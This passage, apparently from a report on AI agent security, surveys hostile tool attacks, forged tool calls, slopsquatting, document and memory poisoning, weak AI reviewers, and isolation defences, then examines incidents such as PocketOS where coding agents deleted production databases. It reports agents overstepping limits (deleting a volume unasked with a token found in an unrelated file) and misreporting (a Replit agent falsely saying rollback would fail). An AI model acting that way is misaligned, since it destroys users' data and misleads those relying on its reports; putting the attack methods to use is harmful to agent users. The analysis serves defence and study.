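Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. A user who installs a currency converter has little reason to read the text that its server sends to the model, although a vendor could argue that these attacks begin only after the user chooses to install a malicious server.

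### Attacks at each stage of a call

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested how models deal with hostile tools, from choosing a tool to handling what it returns. They built 2,000 attack instances from 65 user tasks, six attack goals and 405 hostile tools, most of them altered copies of working ones. Ten models actually ran the tools, and the researchers then inspected the workspace to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal. The attacks had an average success rate of 40.35 per cent across 12 attack types. The table shows the results for the five single attacks.

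| Stage | Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The description contains an instruction | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Calling | The tool asks for an argument it doesn't need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Response | The return poses as the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| Response | The return is a false error that demands an action | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Response | An honest tool fetches a document with a planted instruction | 20.0% | 30.0% |

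GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a tool's output that were made to look like the user's, but it nearly always supplied the unnecessary argument. In the paper's example, that argument is the model's name, which reveals little. A hostile converter could list an account number as an argument in the same way, and it would look like an ordinary part of the tool's schema.

The overall average depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The six attack types in which the agent also had honest tools averaged 26.7 per cent, and the six in which it had none averaged 54.0 per cent. The two groups used different attacks, so the honest tools may not explain the whole gap.

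Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. Their own results only partly support this, and capability alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack (86.4 per cent) and had the highest attack success rate (60.9 per cent), but GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks (84.3 per cent) and its attack success rate was only 37.2 per cent. In the newer test by Shaikh and Montaruli, Fable 5, a leading model, had the lowest rate.

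To weigh safety against usefulness, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of user tasks completed under attack (PUA) by the share of attacks that fail:

net resilient performance = PUA × (1 − ASR)

They also tested a detector that looks for risky tool interactions. It cut average attack success from 40.35 to 28.69 per cent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5 to 48.9 per cent. The combined score rose only from 33.7 to 34.9, and GPT-5's score fell from 53.0 to 46.7. Blocking an unnecessary argument can make the whole tool call fail, even when the user's task depends on that call.

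### Hostile tools that offer to help

An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent without using an instruction that looks out of place. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes hostile tools that offer a plausible service to another tool, such as preparing its input or checking its output. An agent that plans to use the honest tool then calls the hostile one just before or after it. In one demonstration, a tool described as validating financial data raised every share price in the data by 10 per cent. In another, a tool described as checking an address also requested the user's current location.

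Harbour Design's agent could use a fraudulent "account validator" advertised as a way to check bank details before a payment. The agent enters Northfield Paper's correct account number, the validator returns a different number as a correction, and the agent sends the money to that account. The validator's output contains no command, and the employee asked for this payment, so the fraud looks like a routine correction.

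Li and colleagues tested 66 real tools from the collections of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each one, their software wrote a hostile companion tool and gave an agent based on GPT-4o tasks that required the real tool. The agent also called the companion for 50 of the 66 tools. The companions collected data from 48 tools and corrupted the input or output of 45. The standard was lenient, since a tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in five attempts with the companion placed either before or after it. For at least half of the 50 tools, however, the agent called the companion in all five attempts when it was placed before the real tool.

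The researchers built the companions themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do after persuading a developer to install one, not how many such tools exist. A review before installation may not help, because a tool can load a new description from its provider's server after the review.

Li and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the vulnerable tools. Without a defence, a companion placed first was called in 77.8 per cent of attempts, and with one the rate was between 60.5 and 76.9 per cent. The defences did not reduce data theft by these companions. A detector trained to find injected instructions classified most of the corrupted returns as safe, because they contained only data.

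### Tool calls that no model made

In all these attacks, the model has a chance to refuse. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel that could remove that chance. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, presented the flaws at the Black Hat security conference.

A harness should execute a tool call because the model produced it. The flawed software accepted data that merely had the right form, without checking its provenance, the record of where it came from. In the notation used earlier, Exec(aₖ, sₖ₋₁) ran any aₖ in the correct format, including one the model had never written. The safe rule is

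execute a only if a ∈ R

where R is the set of calls that the harness has recorded from the model's own output and has not yet executed. The three companies' flaws differed in what an attacker needed.

| Software | What the attacker needed | Missing check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Authenticated access to the service | Whether the model had written the tool call in the latest message | AWS rejects tool calls that a caller supplies |
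| Google Agent Development Kit: approvals | A way to alter the session history | Whether an approval matched a call that needed one | The kit compares each approval with the recorded tool and arguments |
| Google Agent Development Kit: resumed sessions | A way to submit a function call as a user | Whether the model had written the call | The kit rejects function calls in user messages |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox | Whether a request matched a call by the model | Each request needs a one-time authorisation tied to the model's call |

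All these fixes were in place by the end of July. But AWS left a similar path open in Strands, the open-source code that Ingber and Ivgi say AgentCore's harness is built on. The Strands documentation now warns developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input that a caller can shape. The researchers report that AWS regards this as the customer's responsibility. This can work if developers read the warning, but an application that lets outsiders submit structured messages is still exposed.

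A well-behaved model gives no protection on these paths. Opus 5's low injection rates, for example, don't matter if the harness executes a call without consulting the model. In the earlier formula for expected harm, the two factors that better judgement could reduce, P(adopted) and P(acted on), drop out:

expected harm = P(forged) × P(not stopped) × loss

Google's approval flaw also affected P(not stopped), because an attacker could forge the human consent required for a sensitive call. If Harbour Design required an employee to approve every payment, the rule would give little protection unless the harness could verify that the employee had approved that amount to that account. Vercel closed a related gap in June and now offers approvals signed with a secret key, although developers have to turn signing on.

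The advisories don't state whether anyone used these flaws against a live system. An attacker could do only what the agent's own tools allowed.

### A click that nobody made

In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar missing check in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but did not check that the click came from the user. The security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

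Here the model does run, but it receives a request that looks like a legitimate one from its user. Training it to distrust web pages would not help, because the request does not come from a page. Browsers distinguish a person's clicks from those generated by a script, so software can check whether a person clicked before the model receives the request. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", since the agent then read the data without any visible prompt. The attack also required the user to have installed the hostile extension.

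### Software packages that do not exist

Models that write code can invent the names of packages, the reusable code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails, exposing the mistake. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented one and have it run on the machine of anyone who installs it. A coding agent with command-line access can install the package without a person reading its name.

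This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models refer to packages that do not exist, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. They found that such references made up an average of 5.2 per cent of package references for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

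Churilov put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was within the range of the four commercial models at 4.8 per cent. The best commercial model of 2024 also invented 3.6 per cent, which suggests that the leading models have improved little. Churilov's results don't cover the larger models released since.

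All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could register one name and reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that finding such names costs about $1,160 in model fees. Few people seem to be doing this, though. His list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, and in that time someone registered about 1 per cent of them, the same share as for names he had not published. If all invented names were equally common and 4 per cent of the packages models mention were invented, then 0.04 × 0.01, or one mention in 2,500, would refer to an invented name that somebody registered within six months. Most of these registrations may be harmless. Churilov found one that contained malware, and at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

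Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't stop an agent from installing one that an attacker has prepared. The check catches only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it, so his rates leave out wrong names that somebody had already taken. Those mistakes are more dangerous for an agent because the installation succeeds and the tool return gives no sign that anything is wrong.

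## How false information persists and spreads

A forged email with a wrong account number can cost Harbour Design one payment. If the agent copies that number into the supplier database, every later payment to Northfield Paper goes to the wrong account until somebody corrects the entry. False information can persist after the step where it arrived if it stays in the context, enters the agent's long-term memory, becomes part of a record that others consult, or passes to another agent in a report. Along the way, it often loses details that might have exposed it, such as the sender's address.

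### Later steps of the same run

A planted instruction stays in the context, so the model rereads it each time it chooses an action. Wen and colleagues measured the effect in undefended agents on AgentDojo. In runs of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53 per cent of the time when the instruction arrived with the first tool result, 15.38 per cent with the second, 5.88 per cent with the third and never with the fourth. The last figure is probably zero by definition, because a run that ends after its fourth call has no fifth call to redirect.

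Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of chances the attacker gets, but that can explain only part of it. If the model were equally likely to follow the instruction at each remaining step, a success rate of 60.53 per cent over three steps would mean about 27 per cent per step. An instruction in the second return, with two steps left, would then succeed about 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.734²), three times the measured rate. The early attacks may also have involved easier tasks.

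A claim can also lose its source during a long run. When the context fills up and the harness condenses it, "an email gives Northfield's new account as NP-9920" may become "Northfield's account is NP-9920". The condensed context no longer shows that the number came from outside the firm.

### Poisoned document collections

Many agents search a collection of documents that outsiders can add to, such as Wikipedia or a company's shared files. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested how much false text an attacker would have to add. The retriever, the software that searches the collection, converts the question and every document into lists of numbers and passes the few most similar documents to the model. A planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and then lead the model to the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues wrote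 a separate passage for each purpose and joined the two:

planted text = passage resembling the question ⊕ passage supporting the false answer

When an attacker planted five texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of those questions in one dataset. A large collection offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to outrank the other documents on one topic. The attacker didn't need to read the collection or query the model, but did need to know the question in advance and be able to add text. Adding text is realistic for public collections, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question, and the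 attack still manipulated the answers.

### Long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory saves notes at the end of a session and recalls some of them later. *MemoryDojo* (2026) expresses this in two lines, shown here in slightly adapted notation:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

recallₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After each session, the software updates the agent's memory using a record of everything that happened. In later sessions, it selects what to recall from that memory. An attacker who changes a single tool return changes the record. If the software saves the false content to memory, it can recall that content in any later session, even though the attacker has not touched the memory software or the later requests.

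Early attacks assumed the attacker had more access. *AgentPoison* (2024) searches for a trigger, a string of words that, whenever included in a query, makes the retriever select the planted records. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that this attacker must write directly into the memory and also get the trigger into somebody else's query.

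Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning, and the software saves both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the remark, until the saved question looks harmless but the reasoning still redirects the agent from A to B. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the software retrieves these records as examples and the agent imitates them. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attack queries produced the intended reasoning, and the agent answered 76.8 per cent of the victims' later queries incorrectly.

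The test conditions favoured the attacker. The memories began empty or with four records, and there were only 30 to 50 harmless queries alongside the 10 to 15 attack queries per target. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of patient records fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent, though it stayed above 80 per cent on another medical dataset and in a shopping test. A January 2026 paper cited in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also calls MINJA's conditions idealised.

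*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) made much weaker assumptions than earlier work, giving the attacker only one email and no feedback. The researchers used a local imitation of a personal agent to train a model, MemGhost, to write emails that make an agent save a false memory without telling the user. They then tested it on 56 new cases. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not mention it to the user and acted on it in a later session. When the agent checked its inbox on a schedule with no user present, attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked it to check the mail, the rates were 75.0 and 48.2 per cent.

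The attack failed mainly when the model did not save the false memory. In the scheduled runs, Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 73.2 per cent of cases, and nearly every memory it saved later influenced it. The researchers assumed that the email had already passed any spam filter and that users do not inspect the agent's memory. The preprint is also unfinished, with placeholder text in its limitations section, so its figures are provisional.

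*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports that outside content rarely gets an agent to overwrite its own memory files, though this was tested only in an initial exploration and the paper gives no rate. The two papers can be reconciled, because all five handwritten attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also failed. Attacks on these models often succeed when the attacker can practise on a copy first, but simple attempts fail.

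Gadgil and colleagues mainly studied what happens once a planted passage is in a file that a coding agent trusts. An attacker might get it there through a configuration file that programmers copy from one another. The passages told agents to add code that prints the user's private security key, install an outdated package with known flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 never added that code, but it installed the flawed package in nine of ten trials.

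| Study | Planted material | What the attacker needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five texts per question among 2.7 million | The question, and a way to add documents | 97% on one dataset |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 to 15 queries per target, each repeated in shorter forms | An account on an agent with shared memory | 76.8% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email | The user's address | 48.2% to 87.5% with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 |
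| Gadgil and colleagues | One passage in a trusted file | Control over the file's contents | 0% to 100%, depending on model and goal |

An agent that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it for the next session. In ten three-session sequences, Opus 4.7 always refused to add the code that printed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of each sequence. When it recognised the credit card rule as an injection, it offered to delete the rule and waited for the user's answer. This caution is defensible, since users may not want an agent to edit their files unasked. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, obeyed the instruction about the key in most trials, so a user who switched to it could still have their key exposed.

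Users may not be told when planted text influences an agent. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted text in the files that coding agents load at the start of each session, advising the agents to leave out security checks. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, running two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. Some agents flagged the file as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code.

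There is some evidence of attempts at memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) describes this as an outsider inserting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. According to the website Automation Switch, Microsoft counted 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in 60 days. The count does not show how many worked.

### Records that others treat as a source

An agent's own output can influence its later decisions. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-printing code into a new file in six of ten first sessions. It did so in all ten later sessions, and the researchers suggest that the earlier file made the code look like normal practice. The evidence is thin, because Haiku had obeyed in eight of ten trials when the researchers ran the first session on its own.

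GPT-5.2 did not install the flawed package, but it copied the requirement to install it from a notes file into the main instruction file. Agents open the notes file only when it seems relevant, while the harness loads the main instruction file every time. A later agent would find the requirement in the project's most trusted file, in GPT-5.2's wording.

Suppose Harbour Design lets its agent update supplier records. In September, a forged email announces that Northfield Paper has changed banks, and the agent saves the new details:

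`{"name": "Northfield Paper", "account": "NP-9920", "last_updated": "2026-09-28"}`

In October, a genuine invoice arrives by email with instructions to pay the usual account. The agent, in a new session, looks up the supplier and pays NP-9920. Nothing is wrong with the October email, and the forged one is no longer in the context. The date, which was earlier a sign that the record might be stale, now makes the false entry look well maintained. An employee who checks the payment against the database will find that the numbers match.

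The loss now depends on how soon somebody notices. If the chance of discovery after each payment is q, the expected number of wrong payments is 1/q. With monthly invoices of EUR 4,800 and a q of one half, the expected loss is two payments, or EUR 9,600. If q is one quarter, perhaps because the supplier is slow to chase its bills, the expected loss is four payments, or EUR 19,200. Any other agent that pays from the same database adds to the total.

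### Handovers and reviews between agents

In larger systems, one agent may collect information, a second write it up and a third act on it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, list the spread of malicious information and shared false beliefs among the threats in such systems. Their survey, which covers mainly work from 2022 to 2025, describes research on these interactions as largely exploratory. The better measurements are of single handovers and single reviewers. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted 40.1 per cent of the plausible errors in a sub-agent's summaries. If the next agent independently adopted errors at the same rate, about 16 per cent would survive two handovers. The true share may be higher, because the second report no longer shows whatever made the first agent doubtful.

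A second model reviewing the first one's work may miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues had a model called AgentDoG audit complete records of MemGhost's attacks, including the tool calls. It missed 93.46 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and 40.38 per cent of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to screen MINJA's queries. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 queries on one set of patient records, but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping queries and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patients.

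A weak review can make matters worse if people treat its approval as confirmation. Suppose 1 per cent of entries are planted, and a reviewer misses 93.46 per cent of those and never flags a genuine one. The chance that an approved entry is false is then

0.01 × 0.9346 / (0.01 × 0.9346 + 0.99) ≈ 0.94 per cent

The approval has barely changed the odds.

Asking an agent to report what it did is easy and can expose an attack on its memory. When Zhang and colleagues added a request to list all checks and actions, MemGhost's success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9 per cent of cases, but its reply usually revealed the attack. A user would have to read that reply and remove the entry, which is unlikely for tasks that run in the background.

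### Isolating subtasks

AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before each call, the main agent specifies which fields to return, such as a name and an account number. The harness runs the tool and gives the result to a temporary worker agent, which doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation. The worker fills in the fields, and the main agent receives only those.

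The worker may call further tools. If a call could change something outside the system, a second model, called the validator, first compares it with the user's request and a list of earlier calls. The validator never sees tool returns, so planted text can't reach it directly. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitiser removes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

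| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Isolation only | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
| Isolation, with every return sanitised | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone prevents most attacks but lowers task success by about seven points. The full system recovers those points because it sanitises a return only after the validator has flagged it. Completed tasks of up to three calls fell from 44.46 per cent of all tasks without a defence to 39.78 per cent with the full system, while completed longer tasks rose from 19.08 to 24.58 per cent. The system also used about four times as many tokens (3.25 million against 0.82 million). Against an attacker who refined each attempt automatically, the attack success rate rose to 2.06 per cent overall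 and 6.94 per cent in banking.

A free-text field such as a supplier's "name" can still carry an instruction, because the main agent checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON. False facts are a bigger risk. If the main agent asks for an account number, the worker can return NP-9920 from the forged email as valid JSON, without the odd wording or unfamiliar address that might have raised doubts. The validator won't check the payment either, because it reviews only workers' calls, and the main agent makes the payment itself. Isolation therefore protects Harbour Design against planted commands, but it may make a false bank detail harder to spot.

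### Provenance, expiry and rollback

For false facts, it is more useful to store the source with each entry. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, asking the user to confirm sensitive ones, and logging changes, but they report no tests of these measures. Northfield's record could include the source ("email of 28 September, unconfirmed") and the previous account. Agents largely ignored reliability labels in experiments by Yang and colleagues, so such a label probably helps most when ordinary software enforces it, for instance by holding payments to unconfirmed accounts. The label also has to be kept when the record is summarised. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* describes an attack in which planted text altered a session's summary, entered long-term memory through it, and led the agent to send out the user's data days later.

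Expiry deletes entries after a set time or gives old ones less weight. It suits information that goes out of date, and would have prompted a fresh check of Northfield's 2024 record. It is less effective against attackers because, as Dong and colleagues observe, they can plant a record immediately before the victim's query. A rule that favours recent entries would then rank the forged record above the genuine one. Separate memories for each user would block the basic form of MINJA, unless the attacker took over the victim's account, but would also stop users from benefiting from one another's corrections.

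AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* advises organisations to keep snapshots of an agent's memory so they can restore an earlier version. To choose the right snapshot, Harbour Design would need to know when the false entry arrived, which again requires a record of its source. Restoring the database to 27 September would remove NP-9920 along with every genuine update made since. The firm would still have to find copies of the false entry in reports and other agents' memories, and ask the bank about the payments already sent.

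## When an agent is wrong about the system it is changing

An agent that is mistaken about the system it is working on can do serious damage, even when nobody has planted anything and every page it reads is accurate. Suppose Harbour Design builds a practice copy of its accounts system so that staff can try out the agent with pretend money. The `send_payment` call looks the same in both systems, and only an address or a password in the settings determines whether a real bank moves EUR 4,800. Software companies routinely work this way, and they call the live system that customers use "production" and the practice copy "staging".

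In the notation used earlier, the harness carries out an action a on the actual state of the world, s. The agent chooses a to suit the state it believes in, written here as ŝ. The same deletion then has two different results:

Exec(a, ŝ) → an empty test database

Exec(a, s) → an empty live database

The model learns about s only from its tools, so it may not discover the difference until the action is complete.

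### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

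The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one program sends to another. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a kind of password that a program sends with its requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.

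The agent sent Railway one request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the function name `volumeDelete`. It later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume and the backups stored with it. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, but the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

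The agent was wrong about one fact, the environment the volume belonged to. Railway would have refused the agent's request without the token, but the agent had the token, and Railway had no other check to stop the request.

### Where the founder and the provider disagree

Railway published its version the following Tuesday, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab accepts most of the sequence of events but disagrees with Crane about the token and the backups. The last row of the table uses a statement that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave to ABC News, published in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

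| Point | Crane's first post | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway can't limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | The same, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| The backups | On the same volume, and lost with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
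| The recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Complete 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact |

Each side is partly right about the token. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, and a staging token would have kept the agent out of production. But the only option Abdelwahab lists with finer permissions is a login system for outside apps. He also concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required.

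The two accounts of the backups are more compatible than they seem. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but this described the backups a customer could see. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and Crane had no way to know that these might help him. Abdelwahab does not say which copies the restored data came from.

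Crane counted the "30 hours" from the deletion, while Cooper counted the "30 minutes" from his later contact with Crane. Crane had reached Cooper on X within ten minutes and received a short reply, though he complained in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. Crane himself confirmed the recovery on 26 or 27 April, depending on the report. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Techzine states that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, but it is probably repeating Crane's first post. Most likely, PocketOS worked with a three-month gap in its data for about two days and then got the data back. The recovery came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday.

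Accounts also differ on what the agent was asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". If there was no such command, the agent did not misunderstand a request but took a destructive step that nobody had requested. Crane's post contains no such command, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Railway's agreement with Crane is significant evidence because the company had good reason to point to a careless instruction from its customer if there was one.

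### Other deletions

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted data from a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent was wrong about the rollback, and a user who trusted it might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

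A person and an agent can also misunderstand what the other is doing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev moved one website onto the cloud infrastructure of another, against Claude's advice. He used Terraform, a program that creates or destroys whole computing setups and records everything it manages in a "state file". Grigorev forgot to upload this file, so Claude Code began creating duplicates of things that already existed. He stopped it, had it list the duplicates, and then supplied the file, expecting the agent to continue removing them. Claude instead treated the file as a description of what to replace and issued a "destroy" operation. Because the file accurately covered both websites, the operation deleted two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots Grigorev had counted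 on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that records each structural change as a "migration".

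Older versions of Prisma plan a new migration by replaying all the earlier ones in a scratch copy called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma empties this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but with some hosting companies the developer has to supply its address. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing database structures, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

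The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing afterwards because the old migrations did not include them. Prisma seems to have dropped all 22 tables and recreated 20, which probably explains why two accounts differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that Prisma dropped every table, while Madden, apparently discussing the same case, describes the tables as empty. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

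According to Antipov, the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. It may instead have known that the address was live and run the same command because it believed that a comparison only reads data. A clear "production" label on the address would help with the first mistake but might not help with the second. Requiring a person to confirm any command called "reset" or "drop" would miss both, because the name `migrate diff` doesn't suggest a deletion.

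In a fifth case, from September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The deletion reportedly went through Windows directory links, which make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program that deletes everything under a folder can follow such a link and delete the linked folder's contents too. If that happened here, the agent was wrong about which files it was deleting.

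| Case | False belief | Permission that turned it into damage | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The volume belonged only to staging | A token for the whole account | A confirmation or delay before deletion |
| Replit | Unknown for the deletion; afterwards, that a rollback would not work | Development agent could change production data | A barrier between the two databases |
| Grigorev's websites | The state file listed only what the agent should replace | Right to run Terraform's destroy operation | A person's review of the plan |
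| Opus 5 | The live database could serve as the shadow, or a comparison could not harm it | Direct access to production | A refusal to use the live address as the shadow |
| 48,000 files | Everything under the folder belonged to it (if links were the cause) | Right to delete files outside the folder | A search for links before deletion |

Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. He says people used to wipe their databases with the same commands, because older versions of Prisma suggested a full reset whenever they found a state they couldn't handle. Some tools also print the override option when a warning blocks an automatic run, and an agent trying to finish its task may add it. Madden blames this for a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables, because a settings file pointed at production. His employer makes Prisma, and the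 article promotes a new version with no shadow database, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. It fits the Opus 5 case well, but it fits PocketOS less well because the agent there went looking for a token in an unrelated file.

Crane expected sellers of AI to tell him that a better model would have avoided the mistake, and answered that PocketOS was already running what he considered the best model available. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that older, weaker models had worked on the project without ever wiping the database. That is weak evidence against newer models, because even if every session carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, 50 sessions would pass without one about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A more capable agent may also receive wider access and larger jobs, which give it more opportunities to do harm.

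### Why a confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated, writing that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and had acted without being asked. Crane presents this as the agent going on the record. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, so it is not wholly reliable.

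When the model answered Crane, it had only the text of the session. It had no record of the internal calculations that had produced the deletion request, so it could not look up the cause. An observer with the same session log could have written a similar confession. Crane's question also assumed that there was something to explain, and a model that has learnt to be agreeable is likely to accept the blame.

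Parts of the confession can be checked. A log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and its instructions would show whether they contained the rules it quoted. The agent cited a rule against destructive git commands, which act on a project's stored code, but the deletion was not a git command. No log can confirm the statement "I guessed." The agent may have formed a belief about staging, or it may have produced a likely-looking next command without representing the volume's environment at all.

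Agents' other statements after the event have been accurate in some cases and false in others. In the Opus 5 case, the agent interrupted its work to check for damage and promptly told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault. The statement was accurate and useful, and the agent's behavior does not fit Abdelwahab's claim that an agent which makes a mistake tends to keep going. The Replit agent's statement about the rollback was false. A user who reads only the text has no obvious way to tell an accurate statement from a false one.

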